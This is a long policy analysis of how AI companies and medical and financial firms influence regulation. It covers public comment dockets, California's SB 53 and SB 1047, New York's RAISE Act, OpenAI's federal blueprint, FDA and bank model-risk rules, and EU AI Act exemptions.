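Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave their associations to argue in the legal terms that agencies use.

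Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, since Lauber and colleagues had found that pattern in the food industry's comments on public health. Their discussion section says that businesses most often refer to their own research, but by their own counts universities did so far more, at 40.3% against 15.6% for businesses. Part of that gap may come from the method, which counts any work with an author from the commenter's organisation, since a large university employs thousands of authors. Businesses did stand out in one respect, as 64.1% of their own cited works were preprints that had not been through peer review when the comment arrived. That figure rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present the finding as a question for further research.

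Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. If commenters are steering agencies with their own research, it is mainly a few very active organisations doing so, not industry in particular.

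Tran and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that comments *alone* are a means of information capture. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is narrow. A company's biggest advantage is often knowledge that nobody else has, such as how long its tests take or what an audit would cost it, and it can put that in a letter without citing anything. Judged by its citations, the letter would look thin, even though an agency might depend on it completely. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency and found that they particularly valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which need not come with footnotes.

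Holding length constant also leaves out one way a company might overwhelm an agency, which is by writing more. The business category groups frontier developers with every other company that commented on AI, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's letters differ from a bank's or a startup's. Tran and colleagues also didn't record which policies each comment supported, so their work can't test whether companies ask for rules that match what they already do, although the letters contain the information needed to test this.

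### Whether comments change rules

Dominating a docket helps a company only if the agency responds to its comments. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to invite and consider comments before finalizing a rule, but researchers disagree about how much those comments influence the result. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), which covered more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted. They did not seem to do the same for other groups.

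Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined the comments that agencies cited when explaining their decisions on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies want a record they can defend in court, so they answer the commenters most able to sue them and then do largely what they had planned.

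The two findings can be reconciled. In Love's results, a change still accompanied about a third of the mentions, and one altered definition can matter more to a company than a dozen rejected suggestions. Businesses could be the commenters agencies turn down most often and also the ones who win most of the changes. But Love's results are a reason not to treat an agency's quotation of a company's letter as evidence of influence. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what they got.

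There is not yet much to compare for AI. Many of the 40 dockets were general requests for information, and many had not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure influence. The main duties on frontier developers in the United States come from state legislatures, which are outside the federal comment system. Comments on the draft Great American AI Act seem to have had some effect, but that judgement came from AVERI, which promotes AI auditing and so had an interest in the result.

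### Influence that leaves no file

Companies may have the most influence before there is a draft to comment on. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how industry affects AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers see as a problem, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, industry influence on academic research in 10, and control over information in 9.

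Interviews like these are useful for finding out how influence might work, because the experts have seen parts of the process that never become public. They can't show how often influence occurs or whether any policy would have been different without it. The numbers count how many experts raised a subject, so the fact that 15 out of 17 mentioned agenda-setting doesn't show that it is more powerful than lobbying. Wei and colleagues published the interviews in 2024, before California, New York or Illinois had passed a law on frontier developers and before Anthropic proposed a way to block dangerous releases. An expert who worried then about weak rules or no rules at all might answer differently today.

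*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) instead codes 100 news articles for signs of industry interference in policy. Other researchers can read the same articles and check the coding. The method can show which tactics journalists have reported and give examples of each. But journalists write about influence only when someone notices it, so there will be no article to code if a company privately persuades an official to drop an idea. Conflict attracts more coverage than routine contact, so how often a tactic appears in the news may be a poor guide to how often companies use it. Journalists also tend to assume that companies act from self-interest, which a study of motives would need to test.

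## Writing existing company practice into law

Successive drafts of a bill can show exactly what changed and when, which interviews and news articles can't. Safety frameworks have a long record of such drafts. They began as voluntary company policies, and California, New York and Illinois have since made them compulsory for the largest developers.

### From promise to statute

In July 2023, the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, they promised to have their models tested by people inside and outside the company, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. A company that broke a promise faced no penalty. The government also set up no way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues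 (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Companies made further commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve that later published safety frameworks (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

California's SB 53 then made the practice a legal duty. Lawmakers explained in the law's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, that major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic wrote in a letter of support that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's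 *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

Anthropic was in effect describing a compliance gap close to zero, and its argument about competition fits concern and strategy equally well.

### Who sets the standard, and what breaks it

Under SB 53, a developer decides what its framework commits it to. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including identifying dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks, securing unreleased weights and using outside assessors. It sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a developer must explain at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, but it chooses that point.

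A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. A misleading statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

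The law requires each company to follow its own framework, so what the state can enforce depends on the framework's wording. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until outside testers have confirmed that the model's safeguards work. Another writes that it may consider delaying such a release. If both release a model without the tests, only the first has clearly broken the law, even though it made the more responsible promise. The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework doesn't satisfy the duty to publish one, but the law provides few standards for judging vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

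A company can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but the law doesn't forbid a weaker version. This still improves on the voluntary system, in which some companies weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

New York's RAISE Act borrows the same language and also makes it a violation for a company not to follow its own framework, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, including extra reporting requirements. The state can therefore require more information from companies without passing another law, though companies still write their own frameworks.

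### What California dropped

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state much more control over what the duty required. The table compares it with a stronger draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 and with the version Newsom signed. The details come from the committee's September analysis and a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

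| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt before training, with a way to shut the model down | Publish and follow; disclose whether a shutdown is possible | Publish and follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Explain any decision to release | Publish a summary of risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
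| Changing who is covered | New state board | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Cloud providers | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

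Companies argued over SB 1047 by letter during the summer of 2024. In July, Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to rely more on penalties for actual harm and less on precautions dictated in advance, and to drop a proposed state agency. Wiener amended the bill in August and said that the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns. The amendments removed the agency but kept a smaller board. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. No other letter on either bill is as clearly linked to a change in the text.

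OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, mainly because it thought Congress should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta argued that it would discourage open-weight releases. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against it. Commercial position can explain Meta's opposition fairly easily, given the liability problem that open-weight developers face, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed despite having similar businesses.

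Newsom's veto can't be traced to OpenAI's letter either. In his veto message, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. SB 53 does the same, and he signed it. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they require, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more than his message implied. He may also have changed his mind after reading the report of the expert group he convened between the two decisions.

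Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz appear on neither. Trade associations did most of the arguing against the bill, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. When a company leaves the argument to its association, outsiders have no letter from the company itself to compare with its conduct.

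Committee staff listed thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These included dropping the audits, cutting the maximum fine and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected. The July draft counted the theft of model weights as an incident, but the signed law counts it only if someone dies or is injured. The staff didn't match the changes to particular letters, so the evidence links the changes to the opposition as a whole but not to any one company. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that Wiener softened the bill after industry lobbyists complained.

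In a letter to Wiener, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked him for reducing the detail required in frameworks and transparency reports. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations, a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, no special whistleblower rules, and coverage of risky models regardless of the developer's size. The signed law includes none of these further changes.

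The loss of the audit requirement comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Newsom's expert group had emphasised independent evaluation, legislators added audits to the bill partly for that reason, and staff recorded that the audits were removed to meet opposition concerns. Most accusations of capture have weaker evidence. But there were also reasons unrelated to profit for dropping the audits, since few qualified auditors existed and a bill that kept the requirement might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was. If so, this was weak capture at most, because the law that survived was still worth having.

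### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with whistleblower protections and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill that month after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and the amendments became law on March 27, 2026. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and removed the whistleblower protections. New York kept a faster deadline for incident reports than SB 53's and gained the new office.

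The industry tried to influence the outcome. Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned for months to change the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The American Prospect reported that the industry association Tech:NYC and an investor who opposed the bill had held fundraisers for Hochul, and that the bill's supporters had held one too. It also reported that Tech:NYC wanted the act to be more like California's law.

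But Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites sources who said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association preferred some of the original wording. If the sources were right, lobbying can't be the whole explanation. Hochul may have wanted the same rules as California, or found it easier to defend a text that another governor had signed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

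OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final act and liked having similar laws in two large states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A matching law in New York adds little compliance work for a company that already has to comply in California.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI also wanted compliance in one place to count in others. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, it reportedly asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. OpenAI had signed the Code, so it would have had almost nothing new to do in California. The final law lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting duty if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, but it has no such provision for foreign codes.

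In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI extended the idea to the whole country under the name "reverse federalism". States would develop the rules first, and Congress would then adopt them nationally. The blueprint starts from SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would require safety frameworks, risk evaluations, yearly audits, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protections. Once the federal law was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate matters such as protecting young people and the environmental effects of AI.

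The blueprint goes beyond the state laws by requiring CAISI's tests before release and by making unauthorised access to sensitive model weights a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI also asks for a ban on unevaluated frontier models on government systems, and for legal certainty that would let developers share safety information with one another. These proposals may burden OpenAI less than other developers, because it already works with CAISI on evaluations before release.

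Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined what each provision of the blueprint would need in order to work. Her main concern is that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the evaluations and audits depend on methods, definitions and qualified assessors that will take years to develop. If the override came first, California's rules would disappear before the federal ones could replace them. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the comprehensive framework "in place", but Congress could enact the framework long before anyone can use it.

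Khan also asks who would decide what the rules mean. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, using data they supply, to develop ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Khan argues that even a neutral law amounts to an industry regime if it relies on benchmarks the industry wrote. She accepts that some industry input is unavoidable because most of the expertise is in the labs, so she would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent checks and keep the final say.

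She finds the same weakness in the transparency section as in SB 53. A developer would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to redact. A yearly audit would check whether it had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions were fair. She suggests that developers give a regulator the unredacted version in confidence, and that the law specify what each report must contain.

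Khan also notes that the blueprint covers only catastrophic risks, so it leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. Those harms motivate most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell products. A narrow scope is reasonable for a frontier safety law, since catastrophic risks are unusual enough to need their own rules, but it is also convenient for OpenAI.

### Preemption as a bargain

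Companies have sometimes sought federal preemption without offering anything in return. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Large technology companies and investors supported a moratorium. State attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

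President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they thought stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The order didn't repeal any state law, and New York finished amending its act three months later.

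The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered more in exchange for its three-year limit on state laws, because it would impose federal duties on large developers. That month, OpenAI supported preemption as part of a full federal framework, while Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws.

Both companies prefer national rules. Even in its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The companies differ over what the states should give up before a federal law exists. A company that sells in every state benefits from one set of rules, and so does the public if the national rules are as strong as the ones they replace.

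Preemption would also prevent the states from tightening their rules later, which may benefit a company more than relief from the current rules. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which developers the law covers, and New York's new office can demand more reporting. A three-year limit on preemption would reduce this benefit, since the states could tighten their rules once it expired.

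California made a small version of the same bargain. SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, and committee staff listed that clause among the changes made for the bill's opponents.

### How strong the existing practice is

The best argument for writing company practice into law is that such a law can take effect quickly. SB 53 came into force about three months after Newsom signed it, since the largest developers already had frameworks to publish. For the same reason, Khan considers transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to start. In contrast, Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later the incidents companies had to report still had no settled definition.

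The downside depends on how good the existing practices are. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

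These scores are harsh partly because of the standard. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and SaferAI's researchers helped develop the system behind the criteria. The scores also reflect only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that young industries might score low. Even so, a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

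Wang and colleagues instead measured how far the public record showed companies keeping the promises they had made to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still be protecting its weights. Some of the eleven also barely develop models.

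SB 53 mainly tests whether a company keeps its promises, so a company can do well on that test even if its promises are weak. The law should help most with companies that say one thing and do another, and with those that would otherwise publish nothing. It does much less about a company that honestly publishes an inadequate framework and follows it fully.

A stricter law could still start from company practice by requiring every large developer to match the strongest commitment any of its peers has made on each subject, which is how Stelling and colleagues arrived at 54%. Lawmakers would not have to invent untested standards, and no company could call a requirement impossible while a competitor was already meeting it. However, a company might hesitate to make an ambitious promise if it expected the promise to become compulsory, though one that could meet the standard more cheaply than its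 rivals might be keener to do so.

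## Medical and financial firms that are already regulated

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks only a few years ago, while medical-device makers and banks have worked under detailed rules for decades. If a company's position depends on its compliance gap, the older firms should defend the rules they already meet, and newer software firms should try to stay outside them. Medicine offers the best test because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, opened several dockets on AI in 2025 and 2026, and both kinds of firm submitted comments.

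### Makers of cleared devices

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The most common route to market, known as 510(k), requires the maker to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Afterwards the maker must run a quality management system, a set of procedures for handling complaints, correcting faulty products and monitoring performance. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to AdvaMed (2026), the largest association of device makers.

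An AI device can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, for example because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked how it should monitor such devices once hospitals were using them. AdvaMed told the agency "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" and to rely on existing quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association and Olympus, which makes endoscopes, gave similar advice, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association wanted better incident reports, objecting that the categories on the FDA's reporting form "do not include details on AI-specific risks", so a report may not show whether bias, an invented finding or gradual drift caused an error. The FDA still had not settled the matter in August 2026, when it asked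 how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

AdvaMed also opposes new requirements for outside evaluation. In its February 2026 letter to the Department of Health and Human Services, it asked officials to keep the FDA as "the sole federal regulator of medical devices" and to support voluntary standards instead of "third-party evaluation infrastructures for AI tools". This request suits firms that already know how to deal with the FDA. It is also more reasonable than it would be coming from a frontier developer, because the FDA reviews many of these devices before sale, while frontier models don't need approval from any US agency.

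This fits the pattern, but the letter also lists many rules that AdvaMed wants relaxed. The FDA grants fewer than half of De Novo applications, which are for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device, compared with more than 80% of 510(k) applications. AdvaMed wants the agency to accept more evidence from everyday use and to authorise some devices on condition that their makers meet further obligations after sale. It also wants privacy rules to let companies keep dates and postcodes in health data that counts as anonymous.

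AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked the FDA to comprehensively revise its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. A year later, with the guidance still in draft, AdvaMed complained that parts of it would create "substantial burden without proportionate clinical benefit".

Compliant firms ask for relief because the FDA clears individual products rather than firms. A firm that has cleared ten devices still pays for the review of the eleventh, so each launch reopens its compliance gap. Some of these firms may be arguing against their competitive interest. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a study by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that rules covering a device's whole life favour vendors with regulatory experience and speed up consolidation. A firm that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would welcome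 such rules. AdvaMed's opposition to them suggests that its members care more about their own costs, although the smallest members might also lose from consolidation.

### An exemption for companies already cleared

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical scans, petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, but only for vendors that already held a clearance. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that these vendors could add new capabilities without another submission, as long as they studied how those capabilities performed after sale. Newcomers would still need a 510(k). Yandle treated clauses that exempt whatever already exists as a sign of self-interest, and this proposal resembles them.

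Harrison.ai defended the 510(k) exemption petition in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, writing that "the goal was never to reduce safeguards" and that doctors would get more comprehensive diagnostic support. The American College of Radiology (2026), whose members read the scans, sent the FDA a letter asking that any exemption cover fewer manufacturers and devices and give the agency "direct visibility into exempted devices", in the words of AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

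The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the device, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The refusal went further than the radiologists' conditions by keeping the review before sale for everyone.

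### Software at the edge of device law

Some medical software is exempt from device law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a tool that advises health professionals isn't a device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly, treating software as a device if it scored a patient's risk of a disease or gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, accused the agency of "imposing arbitrary rules on technology development", according to MedTech Dive. Other critics argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

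On January 6, 2026, the FDA gave software makers much of what the coalition had wanted. It now intends to leave alone tools that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as well as some risk scores (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). A program can estimate a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but a program that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours still needs it. The FDA is choosing not to enforce the law against such tools, without declaring that they fall outside it, and can reverse that choice.

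On the same day, the FDA widened its policy on wellness products. A wearable can now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if its maker sells it only for wellness and avoids medical claims. The agency had earlier sent the wearable company WHOOP a warning letter over a blood-pressure feature. Small companies may gain most. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger write that large firms such as Apple and Google had long sold heart-rate monitors without regulation, while cautious smaller firms asked the FDA about similar products and learned that they were regulated devices. The unclear rule had favoured companies willing to take the risk. But Gonzalez and Newberger also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a poorly validated risk score could mislead a doctor.

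The FDA issued both documents without inviting comments, so no docket shows which companies asked for which changes.

Three months later, in *Keeping Patients First* (2026), OpenAI urged the FDA to clarify "how and when AI-based systems are not subject to medical device regulation". It accepted FDA review for systems that diagnose or treat patients but opposed "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions", which would be expensive for a chatbot that can discuss any disease. It also proposed banning AI from posing as a licensed clinician and letting regulators stop trials that present unacceptable risk.

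This request contrasts with OpenAI's frontier blueprint, published two months later, in which the company asked for mandatory government tests of a kind it already took part in. In medicine, OpenAI is a newcomer and wants officials to define where the existing rules end. Its compliance gap explains both positions. A public-spirited explanation also fits, since OpenAI argues that people use ChatGPT when clinics are far away or closed, and a regime that reviews one disease at a time may not suit a general chatbot well.

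The boundary matters most for mental health. The FDA received 116 comments on mental-health chatbots by December 2025. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android* reports that clinicians generally opposed AI as a substitute for a therapist, while some digital health developers wanted the FDA to separate wellness tools from tools that make clinical claims. That separation gives a company some control over its own regulation, because the company writes the claims. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use" on which device law depends. It recommends ways for the FDA to adapt its rules to devices that work through open-ended conversation.

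### Responsibility for the model inside a device

A medical product may run on a general-purpose model that another company trained, so the two companies can disagree over who has to prove it safe. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), whose members include developers of such models, told the FDA that these developers "should not be subject to Quality System Regulation requirements", which would leave the duty with the device maker. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

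The providers were responding to an FDA discussion paper from August 2026. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), one topic in the discussion paper was a master file for general-purpose models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can cite without seeing. This might address the model developers' worry about trade secrets, but it would still bring them partly under device regulation.

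The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents device makers, model developers and hospitals. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asked the agency not to regulate tools that "do not meet the statutory definition of a medical device". A broad association could be expected to settle on this limit, since it burdens none of its members. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and its discussion paper was not even draft guidance, so the agency has yet to choose a side.

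### Banks and model risk guidance

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, set prices and detect fraud. Since 2011, US regulators have expected them to test each model, have it challenged by people who didn't build it, and keep checking it while it is in use. The guidance doesn't directly cover nonbank lenders, and it affects AI suppliers mainly through their bank customers. The compliance-gap model therefore implies that banks will want the same duties for their nonbank competitors, and that those competitors will resist.

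The Treasury asked for comments on AI in financial services in 2024, but three bank regulators changed banks' duties in April 2026. They replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management and withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which take actions on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

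The regulators reduced the banks' duties and did not extend the old ones to anyone else. Small banks gained most directly, while newer lenders without a bank charter lost part of their cost advantage. AI suppliers avoided a formal check on their newest products, but a cautious bank may now hesitate to buy them because it has no agreed test whose results it can show an examiner. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage. Without guidance, a bank that uses the technology may have its duties decided by a court.

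None of this shows that the banks wanted the exclusion. The regulators' reason for it is plausible, because guidance for a fast-changing technology can quickly become outdated, but rapid change is also a reason to supervise the technology.

### Machinery and medical devices in Europe

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. An annex sorts those laws into Sections A and B. Makers of Section A products must meet both the AI Act's requirements and their own sector's, while makers of Section B products answer mainly to their sector's law. Machinery and medical devices both started in Section A, and makers of both wanted to escape double regulation.

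The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, published on July 24, moved machinery to Section B but did not move medical devices. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called the deal on the amendments "a major win for Europe's manufacturers" and said it would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in its first year. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, had sought "a single, sector-specific compliance pathway". Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) credited the industrial exemption to "sustained pressure from Germany".

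Machinery and device makers had similar commercial positions and made similar requests, so their positions don't explain why only the machinery makers succeeded. Political weight may explain it, if MedTech Europe is right about Germany. But the Machinery Regulation is also newer, dating from 2023, while the main regulation on medical devices dates from 2017, so lawmakers had some reason to think machinery law was better prepared for AI. Even so, they did not rely on it as it stood, and the European Commission must still write health and safety requirements for AI in machinery. The change for machinery "long remained contentious", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting.

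Device makers got a delay until August 2028 and may avoid some duplicate requirements. The Commission can limit the AI Act's application where a sector's law contains similar AI-specific requirements. This mechanism covers sectors such as medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Duplicate rules and models that change

AdvaMed argues that parallel requirements from other agencies would be "duplicative, confusing, and inefficient" and would not improve safety. That is true where two rules require the same test and a firm has to document it twice. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of up to €600,000 suggests that the cost can be serious for a small firm, though the association wanted the exemption. The estimate also covers only cost, and to show that a second rule adds no safety, the industry would have to show that the first already catches the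 same failures.

The FDA wrote that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). Testers can try a conventional scan reader on a representative sample of scans and check its limited set of answers, but a chatbot accepts any question and can answer it in countless ways. A White House request for views on AI, quoted in the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care*, said that device regulations were designed for "discrete medical device updates" and may not suit diagnostic tools that update continuously.

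In 2022, Congress let device makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. AdvaMed cites this as proof that device law can adapt. When the FDA refused Harrison.ai the exemption, it suggested using such a plan instead.

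The plans work best for changes that the device maker controls. They help much less when the supplier of a general-purpose model updates it without warning, or when a device becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed. The Consumer Technology Association's proposal to keep model developers outside the quality rules would make unannounced updates harder to address, because the company making the change would have no duty to the FDA. Ordinary monitoring could catch some of these failures, as the device makers say, but only if someone looks for the right signs. That is why the hospitals want incident reports to include AI-specific details.

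## Thresholds and exemptions for smaller and open-weight developers

Laws on frontier models apply above a threshold, which lawmakers can set by training computation, training cost, revenue or capability. Frontier developers therefore can't avoid these laws by limiting what they claim for a product, as makers of medical software sometimes can with device law. Companies that accept the same duties still argue over the threshold, because it determines which of them bear the cost of compliance.

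### Four ways to draw the line

Training computation is the most common measure for setting thresholds. The states' threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, while the EU chose 10^25. A developer can estimate its training computation by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip performs per second and the number of seconds they run.

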